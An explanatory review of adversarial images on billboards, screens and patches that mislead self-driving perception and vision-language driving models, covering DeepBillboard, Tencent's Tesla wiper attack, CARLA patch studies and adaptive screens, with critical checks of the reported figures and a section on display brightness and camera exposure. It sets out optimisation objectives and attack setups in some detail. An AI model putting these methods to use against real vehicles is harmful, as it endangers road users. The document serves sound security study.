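Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended the average to random backgrounds and positions, so that one patch could work in scenes its maker had never seen. When they put a printed sticker next to a banana, the network's label changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The network must choose one label for the whole image, so a sufficiently salient patch can determine that label whatever else the image contains. Brown and colleagues expected an object detector, which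 can label several objects at once, to add a toaster and still find the banana. If so, a billboard should be better at creating a false object than at hiding a pedestrian elsewhere in the scene.

### A printed billboard and a steering angle

*DeepBillboard* applied joint optimisation to a roadside board, using frames from real drives where Athalye and colleagues had used mostly simulated conditions. Its targets were neural networks that convert a single camera image directly into a steering angle. The algorithm looks for the printed picture Δ that maximises the total steering error over all frames:

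Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*( *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>*(Δ)), *A<sub>i</sub>* )

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is one frame of the video, and *p<sub>i</sub>* fits the picture onto the board as it appears in that frame. The network *f* produces a steering angle, and *L* measures how far that angle is from the reference angle *A<sub>i</sub>*.

The experimenters first put up a plain board with contrasting corners and filmed it while driving past at 10 mph (16 km/h) along three slightly different paths. The corners showed where the board was in each frame, and the plain surface showed how the light changed its colour. For each frame, the algorithm changed only the pixels that most affected the steering, so that improvements for one frame would be less likely to undo those for another. It also favoured colours that a printer could reproduce.

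They then printed the pictures on a 6 by 4 foot (1.8 by 1.2 metre) board and drove past at 20 mph (32 km/h), filming from about 30 metres away until the car had passed. Some pictures were meant to turn the steering left and others right. The table compares the average error that the algorithm predicted from the first videos with the error in the new ones.

| Light and direction | Predicted error | Error with printed board | Frames above 19.8° |
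|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny, right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk, left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

The steering error exceeded the 19.8° threshold in 268 of 900 frames. With a blank white board the steering stayed almost straight, so the pattern caused the errors, not the board itself. However, the printed pictures lost between 23% and 68% of their predicted effect. *DeepBillboard* describes the loss as slight in many cases, which understates it. The algorithm had used videos of the same board on the same road, so an attacker with less preparation would probably lose more of the effect.

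The threshold may also exaggerate the danger of the errors. At 20 mph, a car travelling 19.8° off course would drift one metre sideways in a third of a second. A real car would drift less in that time because it takes a moment to change direction after its wheels turn.

A person drove the car, and the network only processed the recorded video afterwards. If the network had been steering, its first mistake would have changed the camera's view of the board, perhaps to one in which the pattern no longer worked. The experimenters filmed some deliberately abnormal driving to cover such views. The results are evidence that a printed pattern can cause model errors, but they cannot show whether a car would have left its lane.

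The network's training also mattered. In digital tests, the average error for one of the four networks ranged from 0.44° to 25.01° across seven recorded scenes. That network's developers had trained it on images cropped to the road surface, which probably made it less sensitive to things beside the road.

### The television and the wipers

*DeepBillboard* had to predict how a picture would look after printing and filming. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a way to avoid most of that prediction by using the real screen and car in the optimisation.

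The lab, a security research team at the Chinese company Tencent, used a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1. The car detected rain using a camera with a 120-degree fisheye lens, whereas many cars use an optical sensor on the windscreen. A neural network estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that the glass was wet, and the wipers started if the estimate was high enough.

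The team had broken into the test car's computer, so they could feed it images and read the network's estimate. They could not calculate each pixel's effect because parts of the network were compiled, and they treated those parts as a black box. Each attempt also took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need huge numbers of attempts. So they used a search in which a group of candidate images gradually moves towards the best ones found so far. The search raised the estimate for one image from 0.01 to 0.82 with almost no visible change, and the wipers started when the team uploaded the altered image.

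That image altered pixels across the whole camera frame, which nobody can do from outside the car. For the physical test, the team displayed candidate images on a television, recorded them with the car's camera and used the resulting estimates to choose the next candidates. Every measurement therefore included the effects of the screen, windscreen, lens and image processing. Scattered dots barely raised the estimate, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. A texture resembling water or stone worked, and the team reported that it had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

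The failure of the dots suggests that the glow of a television was not enough to start the wipers. But the white paper gives no success rate, screen size, brightness or distance. It also doesn't mention averaging over distances or angles, so a picture tuned in this way might stop working once the car moved.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply with its summary of the research. Tesla said that the television stood directly in front of the windscreen. Tesla called this "not a real-world situation that drivers would face" and denied that it was a safety or security issue. It added that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that drivers could switch to manual control.

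Tesla is right about the position of the television. A screen one metre wide fills about 53 degrees of a camera's view from one metre away, but less than 6 degrees from ten metres. With a 120-degree lens, that is a drop from almost half the width of the view to about a twentieth. The lab suggested that an attacker could use a roadside display or the advertising screens on the rear windows of Chinese taxis, but the white paper reports no test of either. A successful attack would also be more of a nuisance than a danger, since it makes the wipers run on a dry windscreen.

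The reply is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the method. An optimised picture on a screen made a production car do something physical, and the same search could be tried on any function whose estimate the attacker can read, though other functions may be harder to fool. The wiper network detected a texture that could appear anywhere on the glass, while a false pedestrian needs a plausible shape and position. When the same team tried to hide a lane marking with patches on the road, the patches that worked were so conspicuous that the team expected a driver to notice them.

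### A bus shelter and a billboard in simulation

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested patches on three vision-language models that recommend driving actions: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They ran all the tests in CARLA, a driving simulator.

In one scenario, the simulated car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is on it. A patch one metre square covers a bus shelter's advertising panel, and the attacker wants the model to recommend accelerating. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h on a motorway beside a concrete barrier. A roadside billboard displays a patch two metres by one, and the attacker wants the model to recommend turning right, towards the barrier.

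The optimisation needed only the models' answers. It tried pairs of opposite random changes to the patch and adjusted the patch towards the changes that worked better. It scored each answer by how close its meaning was to a target sentence, such as one saying that the road was clear and the driver should accelerate. It evaluated about 6,000 candidates for each patch.

The attack success rate is the share of sampled frames in which the model recommended the attacker's action. The last column gives the share of frames in which the model's description mentioned the pedestrian, without and with the patch.

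| Model | Unsafe action, no attack | Success, bus shelter | Success, billboard | Pedestrian mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% → 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% → 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% → 48.2% |

The drop in the last column differs from what Brown and colleagues expected of detectors, because the pedestrian was far from the bus shelter's panel in the image. Unlike a detector, a vision-language model doesn't output each object separately, so a patch in one place may distort its description of the whole scene. The measure is crude, though, because Fernandez and colleagues searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "person", which would count "no pedestrian ahead" as a mention.

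The success rates are high for such a small patch. At ten metres from the crossing, the bus-shelter patch filled 5–7% of the image's width. Dolphins works with images 336 pixels wide, so if the software scales down the whole frame, the patch would be about 17 to 24 pixels across. Very little fine detail could survive at that size, so the effect would have to come from broad areas of colour.

Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Fernandez and colleagues say that patch size and distortion caused failures beyond 30 metres and within 5 metres. A car at 85 km/h covers the 25 metres between those points in about one second. At their sampling rate of one frame every half-second, that allows two or three successes in a row. Yet they report average runs of up to 7.8 successes for the billboard. Until someone explains the difference, the general finding that patches can mislead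 these models is more reliable than any exact rate or ranking.

The simulation rendered the patch as part of the scene and left out most of what happens between a real screen and a camera, including the effects of the LED grid, flicker, glare and a dirty windscreen. The optimisation varied the patch's position by a few pixels and its brightness by up to 10%, a much narrower range than a real approach would produce. Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that weaknesses found in simulation carry over reliably to physical systems. The losses in *DeepBillboard*, where the prediction came from real video, are a reason to doubt that. The success rate also counts recommendations, not collisions or changes in the car's path. Fernandez and colleagues call for tests with physical displays on a closed course.

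### Patterns on unseen models

An attacker who does not know which model a car uses needs a pattern that transfers, that is, one that also misleads models it was not optimised on. Patterns can transfer because models trained on similar images often rely on similar features.

Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four image classifiers and tested it on a fifth. The patch needed to be much larger than in attacks where the target classifier is known. A printed patch also had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture, which a distant billboard rarely does.

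*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, a companion study by the group that ran the bus-shelter tests, made a separate patch for each of the three driving models and tested each patch on all three. Each cell below gives the success rate at the simulated crossing, then on the motorway.

| Patch optimised on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
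|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% / 78.3% | 58.3% / 61.7% | 62.1% / 65.4% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% / 64.2% | 84.4% / 85.7% | 68.5% / 70.8% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% / 68.1% | 72.1% / 74.3% | 71.7% / 73.9% |

The patches succeeded in 58–74% of frames on models that were not used to optimise them, which suggests that keeping a car's model secret would offer limited protection. However, each result comes from only five trials, and all the patches stayed in the same two simulated scenarios, so the study does not show whether they would work on a new street.

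The study's explanation for the transfer is doubtful. It argues that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD because these models have similar vision encoders, the parts that turn images into numbers. This argument relies on a transfer rate, defined as a patch's success on the new model divided by its success on the original one. For LeapVAD patches tested on OmniDrive at the crossing, the study reports a rate of 0.85, but its formula gives 72.1 ÷ 71.7, or about 1.01. The motorway figure has the same error. With both figures corrected, transfer is stronger between OmniDrive and LeapVAD than between Dolphins and LeapVAD, even though the study treats the encoders of OmniDrive and LeapVAD as less alike.

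The two studies also report different results for OmniDrive, which a patch at the crossing fooled in 71.8% of frames in the first and 84.4% in the second. The first study mentions queries only to Dolphins when describing its optimisation. If it used the Dolphins patch on every model, its results for OmniDrive and LeapVAD were already tests of transfer, which could explain the lower figure.

In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) digitally altered driving videos, using other models to compute the changes. The attack succeeded on 46–47% of videos with the driving model Dolphins. It succeeded more often with two general-purpose models, reaching 71% for Video-LLaVA and 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL on one of the two video collections. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training for driving gave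 Dolphins some resistance.

A model's apparent resistance could also come from how success was measured. An attack counted as successful if the descriptions before and after it had less than half their words in common, even if the meaning was the same, so a model that describes every drive in similar phrases would look more resistant. The attack also changed pixels on moving objects throughout the frame, which a billboard cannot do, so the figures are weak evidence about patches on screens.

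Patterns computed on substitute models, without querying the target, have also transferred to a physical vehicle. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that physical patches cut the route completion rate of a vehicle driven by a vision-language model by 61.11% and that it crashed into another vehicle. An effect on the whole driving system is stronger evidence of danger than a wrong recommendation in a simulator. The paper names roadside billboards as a possible place for such patterns, but its physical method was to attach patches to objects or change the objects' surfaces, not to show a pattern on a screen.

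## What does a screen gain by changing its image as the car approaches?

A billboard 15 metres ahead of a camera looks four times as wide as it did at 60 metres. If it stands ten metres to the side of the car's path and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixel widths, its centre also moves from about 170 pixels off the middle of the frame to about 670. The scenery around it changes too. A screen can show a different picture for each of these views, whereas a printed picture has to be a compromise between them all, which expectation over transformation computes.

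The invented figures for pictures A, B and C show the possible gain. Picture C, the best of them for a printed board, succeeds in all three views 21% of the time. A screen could show A at 60 metres, B at 30 and C at 15, and would succeed 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.55, or about 51%, of the time. In general, if the attacker sorts the possible views into groups,

max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* *J<sub>k</sub>*(*a*) ≤ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* max<sub>*a*</sub> *J<sub>k</sub>*(*a*)

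Here *J<sub>k</sub>*(*a*) is the average success of picture *a* in group *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of views in that group. The left side is the highest average success possible with one picture, and the right side is the highest possible with a separate picture for each group. In theory, switching therefore never does worse than showing one picture. In practice, an algorithm rarely finds the best picture, and splitting the views leaves it fewer images to learn from in each group, so switching can make an attack less successful. Switching also requires information about where the viewer is.

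### A billboard with its own camera

In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) simulated a billboard with a built-in camera that estimates the position and direction of an approaching car. All their tests took place in the driving simulator CARLA. NYU Tandon, the team's engineering school, announced that they had "erected a digital billboard on the side of a highway" and explained later in the announcement that the highway was simulated.

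The target was a neural network that takes a small camera image (200 by 88 pixels), the car's speed and a suggested direction, and outputs steering and speed directly. The attacker has full access to this network and chooses a path for the car. For each position *p<sub>i</sub>* along that path, the algorithm knows the steering *s<sub>i</sub>* that would keep the car on it, and it looks for a picture *a* that minimises

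Σ<sub>*i*</sub> E<sub>*e*</sub> | *N*(*T*(*a*, *e*, *p<sub>i</sub>*)) − *s<sub>i</sub>* | + *R*(*a*)

*N* is the steering network, and *T* gives the camera's view of the billboard from position *p<sub>i</sub>* under conditions *e*, such as blur and changed lighting. *R* penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would not record.

The car's positions are not known in advance, because each picture changes the steering and thus where the car will be when its camera records the next one. The algorithm computes a picture, simulates the car's response, adds the new position to its list and repeats until the pictures are consistent with the simulated path.

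In one scenario, the attack aimed to make a car driving straight swerve left onto the wrong side of the road. This took a sequence of pictures, as a single picture failed. The same sequence also worked in simulated heavy rain with traffic, where the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. In the other scenario, the attack aimed to make a car that should have turned right go straight on towards the billboard, and one picture was enough, even at dusk. The difference may arise because the billboard stays near the middle of the camera's frame when the car drives towards it, so its appearance changes less.

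The first scenario is the clearest case in which switching images succeeded where a fixed image failed. However, Patel and colleagues describe individual runs and give no success rates, so the result shows only that such a sequence exists for one network at one simulated location. An extended version, *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022), also used CARLA.

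The attack was also easier because the network controlled the wheel directly. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested two attack strategies on three open-source driving systems in CARLA. Some attacks produced false steering or stopping commands, but in some of the systems a control module or a GPS-based rule overrode them.

### Screens that hide a parked car

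*Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at Ben-Gurion University. The researchers fixed 28- and 32-inch flat screens to the back and side of a Hyundai Elantra parked in an underground car park. They then walked around the car with a phone camera, keeping four metres away, and ran the video through YOLOv2, an object detector published in 2017. The attack success rate was the share of frames in which YOLOv2 reported no car, including frames in which it labelled the car a bus or a truck.

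With an unchanging picture on a single screen at the back, the best success rate was 43%. Adding a second screen, also with an unchanging picture, raised it to 74%, because at least one screen then faced the camera from more angles.

Changing the pictures had a less consistent effect. Hoory and colleagues optimised the pictures to lower one of three values: the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains any object), its score for the label "car", or the product of the two. The table gives each method's success rate when the screens showed one to four pictures in turn as the camera moved.

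| View and number of pictures | Objectness | "Car" label | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, one | 0% | 9.5% | 90% |
| Side, two | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Back, one | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74% |
| Back, two | 40% | 81% | 67.6% |
| Back, three | 29.4% | 35.4% | 63.7% |
| Back, four | 25.1% | 17.4% | 51.9% |

The study's headline figure of 90% came from an unchanging picture. Going from one picture to two improved the result in two of the six comparisons and worsened it in three. The best result from the back rose from 74% to 81%, but those figures come from different optimisation methods. Rates from the side ranged from 0% to 90% for a single picture, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

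Hoory and colleagues hid the Elantra in 80% of frames over a quarter of a circle by using the best arrangement for each view. When they moved the screens to other cars without recomputing the pictures, the same detector missed a Fiat Tipo, which resembles the Elantra in shape and colour, in 71% of frames and a Toyota Corolla in 51%. The attack mostly failed against other detectors. It succeeded in at most 13.8% of frames with YOLOv3, the next version, and did not transfer to two detectors of a different design. Even with YOLOv2, the original detector, the attack hid the car in at most 23.2% of frames in the open on a sunny day.

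The published tables give no rate for the same car with its screens switched off or playing an ordinary video. A large screen covers part of the car's shape, so the detector might have missed the car in a few frames anyway. The experiment also provides little evidence about traffic at speed. A person switched the pictures by hand, and a car at 50 km/h covers four metres in less than a third of a second. Hoory and colleagues had other uses in mind, namely a parked car avoiding a drone and a lorry avoiding a speed camera.

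### Misreading a sign that the screen does not touch

Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to make a detector mislabel an object some distance from the screen. Two small robot cars at Drexel University approached a crossing on different roads. One carried a seven-inch LCD screen on its side. The other had a camera and was supposed to obey a traffic sign telling it to go straight, turn or watch for pedestrians. The researchers designed the picture on the screen to make the second car's detector label that sign as a stop sign, so that the car with the screen could cross first.

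A detector uses the pixels around a sign as well as the sign's own pixels to judge it. Chahe and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of the camera image that influenced the detector most, and these parts shifted as the cars and the sign moved. A picture on a screen may therefore be in an influential area when the car is far away but outside it when the car is close.

A careful car might check a detected sign against its lidar and ignore one that floats in empty space. The false stop sign therefore had to appear exactly where the real sign stood. The algorithm looks for the picture *δ* with the highest value of

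*O*(*δ*) = E<sub>*i*∈*M*</sub>[ *p*<sub>target</sub>(*i*) · *p*<sub>obj</sub>(*i*) · IoU(*b<sub>i</sub>*, *b*<sub>orig</sub>) ]

- *M* is the set of boxes proposed by the detector that overlap the real sign.
- *p*<sub>target</sub>(*i*) is the probability that box *i* contains a stop sign, given that it contains something.
- *p*<sub>obj</sub>(*i*) is the box's objectness.
- IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by box *i* and the real sign's box, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch.

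Because the terms are multiplied, the picture needs a high value on all of them. A box with a stop-sign probability of 0.9, an objectness of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8 scores 0.65. If the probability and objectness stay the same but the overlap is only a third of the combined area, the score falls to 0.27.

To make pictures for different positions, the team recorded drives with the camera and lidar together. They then used k-means clustering to sort the frames into near, middle and far groups, according to the distances from the camera car to the screen and the sign. K-means places three centres among the measurements, assigns each frame to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats the last two steps. The team optimised one picture for each group and, for comparison, a single picture for all the frames.

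The screen's colours were a bigger obstacle than its position. A picture pasted into a recorded frame is sharper and more vivid than the same picture on an LCD that a camera has filmed. Chahe and colleagues trained a small neural network, SIT-Net, to imitate the change. They showed many patch-like images on the screen, filmed them, and cropped and straightened the recordings so that each original had a matching filmed version. SIT-Net learned to turn the originals into the filmed versions by minimising three quantities:

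- the average squared difference between its output and the filmed image, pixel by pixel;
- the difference between the two images in the features that an existing image-recognition network extracts from them, such as edges and textures;
- the roughness of its output, which keeps the prediction smooth.

During optimisation, the algorithm passed each candidate picture through SIT-Net, then placed it in a frame and ran the detector. The algorithm could calculate how changing a pixel on the screen would alter the detector's output after the change of colour. Unlike Tencent's search, which filmed every candidate on a television, SIT-Net requires filmed examples only once, but it is valid only for the screen, camera and lighting used to film them.

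The pictures worked in a minority of frames on the real screen when the team used SIT-Net. Without it, they worked only when pasted into recorded frames. A frame counted as a success if the detector reported a stop sign instead of the real sign with a confidence above 0.5. The team evaluated about 1,000 frames for each sign.

| Real sign | Switching pictures | One picture on the screen | Printed picture | No picture |
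|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Switching raised the success rate for all three signs, by 3 to 10 percentage points. A single picture on the same screen achieved 75–84% of the success rate that switching did. This is better evidence for a benefit than the car park experiment, because switching helped with every sign. However, consecutive frames of a video look much alike, and Chahe and colleagues do not say how many separate drives the 1,000 frames came from.

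The gap between screen and print is much larger, but it doesn't show that screens are inherently better. Chahe and colleagues blame the printed pictures' weakness on the need to use colours that a printer can reproduce. They describe no equivalent of SIT-Net that learned how printed colours look to the camera. Printed patterns have worked in other experiments, including those in *DeepBillboard*.

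Chahe and colleagues call their work the first successful attack of this kind on real-world autonomous driving systems. Their vehicles were robots, and the detector was a version of YOLOv5 that they had trained on about 1,800 images. They optimised the pictures using indoor recordings and report that the pictures remained effective outdoors, but give no success rates for the outdoor tests. They measure their main results in frames, not in how often the camera car stopped.

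### Choosing the next image from the car's reaction

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system that chooses its images based on what the car behind it does. They put a screen and a rear-facing camera on a lead car and tried to lure the following car to a destination the attacker chose.

Before the drive, an algorithm computes five pictures, each meant to produce a different amount of steering to the left or right, or none. It repeatedly searches for the background and navigation signals that weaken the current picture most, then improves the picture against them, rather than averaging over random conditions. During the drive, software on the lead car estimates how far the follower is from the attacker's route and which way it is pointing. The software works out the steering that would bring the follower back to that route and shows the picture whose intended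 effect is closest. If a picture has too little effect, the error grows and the software picks a stronger one, which it could not do with a fixed sequence of pictures.

Sun and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator on two driving models: SimLingo, which combines vision and language, and TCP, a smaller network that predicts the car's path. Each model drove 39 routes, and a hijacking counted as successful if the car came within about six metres of the attacker's destination in time. The attacks diverted each model on 34 of its 39 routes. Across both models, 25 of 26 attempts succeeded on routes with one junction, and 20 of 26 succeeded on routes with three. Simulator crashes caused some of the failures, so not every failure shows that the driving model withstood the attack.

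The individual pictures were less reliable than these totals suggest. The steering moved in the intended direction after 73% to 79% of picture changes, but any movement that way counted, however small, so the figure might be around half by chance alone. Feedback could explain how such imprecise pictures led to so many successful diversions. The driving models may also have partly followed the car in front, although they still had directions for their original route. Sun and colleagues report no run in which the lead car drove the same route with a blank screen or a single unchanging picture, so it is unclear how much of the result came from switching pictures, or from the screen at all.

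Another test of the pictures used small robot cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. In one room, the robot's average steering angle was 20.5° to the left while the phone showed the "left" picture and 13.1° to the right with the "right" picture. With no picture, it stayed within 1.4° of straight ahead. The real screen therefore strongly affected steering. But the phone showed the pictures in a preset order, so the test did not cover the system's main new feature, which is using feedback to choose the pictures.

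*ControlLoc* (2024) used printed patches on a saloon car in its physical tests, one for each direction of attack, and succeeded in 77.5% of cases on average. Sun and colleagues cite it as an earlier attack with a display on the back of a car, but this result is evidence about printed patches. It shows that an attack does not always need a changing image.

### What would be hard on a public road

The experiments differ in what they assume, and none of them attacked the driving system of a production car.

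| Study | Medium | Access to the attacked model | How the screen followed the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Simulated billboard | Full | Simulated camera on the billboard |
| Hoory and colleagues | Real screens on a parked car | Full | A person switched the pictures |
| Chahe and colleagues | LCD screen on a robot car | Full | Lidar |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated screen; phone on a robot car | Full, or a related model | Camera and GPS in simulation; preset order on the robot |

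Measuring the viewer's position is probably the easiest requirement to meet. Sun and colleagues estimate the distance to the car behind by multiplying the camera's focal length by the car's real width, then dividing by the car's width in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixel widths, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 150 pixels wide at 12 metres. A five-pixel error changes the estimate by only about 40 centimetres, which matters little if each displayed image has to work over a range of several metres.

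At 50 km/h with two-second gaps, cars are about 28 metres apart, so one car may be 50 metres from a billboard while another is 22 metres away. The billboard can show the right image to only one of them. A screen on the back of a vehicle largely avoids this problem, because the car directly behind has the closest view and blocks part of the view for the others. That car also stays at a fairly steady distance, so the screen has less need to change its image to suit the distance.

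The attacker's hardest requirement is knowing the target model. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker can obtain a driving model's internal numbers from the make and model of the car. The make and model may identify the system a car uses, but they don't provide a copy of its software, and Tencent's researchers had to break into their Tesla's computer to read the network's output. Pictures computed on a related model may be enough. In a small test on four routes, pictures made for one version of TCP led cars running two other versions along 79–100% of the attacker's route. But those versions share much of their design, and the pictures in the car park worked poorly even against the next version of YOLO.

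An attacker would also need to know the camera. Chahe and colleagues trained SIT-Net on recordings of their own screen, and without SIT-Net their success rate was zero. For a production car, the recordings would have to include the effects of its windscreen, lens and proprietary image processing. Someone who owned the same model could point its camera at a screen, but would still have to get the frames out of the car. A software update could also change the processing or the detector.

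## How do brightness, daylight and distance alter the recorded image?

Daylight can wash out the picture on a screen. The reflected light adds roughly the same amount to every area, bright or dark. White and black areas still differ by as much as before, but the ratio between them, the contrast, gets smaller:

*C* = (*L*<sub>peak</sub> + *L*<sub>r</sub>) / (*L*<sub>black</sub> + *L*<sub>r</sub>), where *L*<sub>r</sub> = *ρE* / π

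- *L*<sub>peak</sub> and *L*<sub>black</sub> are the luminances of the panel's white and black areas in a dark room.
- *E* is the illuminance, the amount of light arriving at each square metre of the panel, in lux.
- *ρ* is the reflectance, the share of that light which the panel reflects.
- *L*<sub>r</sub> is the luminance of the reflected daylight. The π is there because a matt surface spreads the reflected light over all directions in front of it.

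*Liquid crystal display and organic light-emitting diode display*, a review of display technology, uses the same ratio to compare televisions.

In strong sunlight of 50,000 lux, a panel that reflects 5% of the light has a reflected luminance of about 800 cd/m². The table compares a television, an LED billboard and a poster under this sunlight and under street lighting of 10 lux. The television has a peak luminance of 400 cd/m² and a black level of 0.4 cd/m². The billboard emits 6,000 cd/m² by day and 300 cd/m² at night, and its black areas emit no light. The poster's white paper reflects 80% of the light and its black ink reflects 5%.

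| Medium | Contrast in sunlight | Contrast at night |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 1.5 to 1 | about 700 to 1 |
| LED billboard | 8.5 to 1 | about 1,900 to 1 |
| Printed poster | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

The poster has higher contrast than both screens in sunlight, because the sun brightens its white areas far more than its black ones. At night its contrast stays the same, but its white areas have a luminance of only about 2.5 cd/m².

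The assumed reflectance makes a large difference. The same review assumes 1.2% for televisions with an anti-reflection coating, which would raise the television's contrast in sunlight to about 3 to 1. In LED panels, the reflector under each LED also reflects daylight, as *Mini-LED, Micro-LED and OLED displays* (Huang, Hsiang and colleagues, 2020) describes. Manufacturers can reduce this reflection by using tiny LEDs and covering the rest of the panel in black. The formula also leaves out mirror-like glare, which appears only at certain angles and could briefly hide part of the picture as a car drives past.

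These figures are consistent with how well people can read screens in bright light. According to *Investigation of Enhanced Ambient Contrast Ratio in Novel Micro/Mini-LED Displays*, indoor televisions are easy to read only below about 500 lux, while LED panels brighter than 7,000 cd/m² are readable outdoors under a clear sky. Low contrast could help explain why the screens on Hoory and colleagues' parked car worked poorly in the sun, although the experimenters changed the surroundings as well as the light.

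Reflected daylight also dilutes colours, because it is close to white. Suppose each colour filter in the camera responds to only one of the panel's three colours. A pure red area on the sunlit billboard would then produce green and blue signals about 12% as strong as the red one. On the television they would be 67% as strong, turning the red pale pink. A stop sign would keep its outline and might still be recognised, but a computed patch that depends on particular hues would lose much more of its effect.

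### How bright roadside screens may be

Regulators limit the luminance of advertising screens mainly to protect drivers from glare. The Department of Transport and Planning's *Requirements and Guidelines for Illuminated Outdoor Advertising Signage* (2023) apply to signs near main roads in the Australian state of Victoria. They set the following maximum average luminances, in cd/m²:

| Conditions | Larger signs | Signs up to 3 m², such as bus shelters |
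|---|---|---|
| Full sun on the face | No limit | No limit |
| Other daytime | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Twilight or overcast | 700 | 400 |
| Night, brightly lit district | 350 | 200 |
| Night, moderately lit district | 250 | 150 |
| Night, dark district | 150 | Not permitted |

Inspectors measure these values with the whole sign showing white, and a sign that runs by day needs a light sensor to adjust its brightness automatically. The rules differ even within Australia. The *Digital Signage Policy* (2024) of OMA, the country's outdoor advertising trade body, lists one type of zone in New South Wales with no daytime limit. In England, *The Town and Country Planning (Control of Advertisements) (England) Regulations 2007* limited certain classes of advertisement to 600 cd/m², or 300 if the lit area exceeded 10 square metres. At 300 cd/m² in full sun, the contrast would be less than 1.4 to 1.

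The US trade body OAAA limits the light that reaches a point in front of the billboard, not the luminance of the panel. Its *Recommended Digital Brightness Guidelines* (2026) allow a billboard to add at most 0.3 footcandles (about 3.2 lux) to the existing light, measured 250 feet (76 metres) away for a board 14 by 48 feet (4.3 by 14.6 metres). Dividing 3.2 lux by the ratio of the board's area to the distance squared gives about 300 cd/m² for an all-white picture, close to Victoria's limits at night. However, a picture that is nine-tenths black could have highlights of 3,000 cd/m² and add no more light than the white one, if the panel's controller permitted it.

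Electronic road signs can be brighter than advertisements. *Legibility of LED based variable message traffic signs* (Sørensen, 2011) describes tests in Denmark with a sign whose luminance could be set from about 800 to 13,000 cd/m². An operator adjusted it as the daylight changed, because reflected light can otherwise leave a message with little contrast.

### Exposure and clipping

A camera sensor has a much smaller range than the scenes it records, so the camera has to choose which part of the range to keep. *Performance Analysis of Visible Light Communication Using CMOS Sensors*, which concerns sending data to cameras through LED light, gives a formula for the resulting pixel value. In simplified form it is

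*v* = 118 × (*L* / *L*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>1/γ</sup>

Here *L* is the total luminance of a point, including reflected daylight. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the luminance that the camera records as 118, a medium grey on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A longer exposure time, a wider aperture or more amplification lowers *L*<sub>0</sub>. The exponent compresses bright values. With γ at its common value of about 2.2, *v* reaches 255 when *L* is about 5.4 times *L*<sub>0</sub>. Brighter points are also recorded as 255, an error that photographers call clipping.

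In the sunlit example, an exposure set for a grey surface beside the screen makes *L*<sub>0</sub> about 2,900 cd/m². The camera then records the billboard's black areas at level 66 and its white areas at level 175. The television's picture spans only levels 66 to 79, so the camera has about 13 levels to represent everything on it. Later processing can increase the contrast, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor.

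The problem reverses at night. If the camera exposes for a street-lit road at 1 cd/m², everything above 5.4 cd/m² clips. A billboard with a peak of 300 cd/m² then loses all detail in areas brighter than 2% of that peak. On an ordinary display, that threshold is a colour value of only about 41 out of 255, so nearly the whole picture merges into white. Clipping also changes hues, because each colour channel reaches its maximum separately. A dark red with RGB values of 200, 30 and 40 would be recorded as roughly 255, 185 and 247, which is pink.

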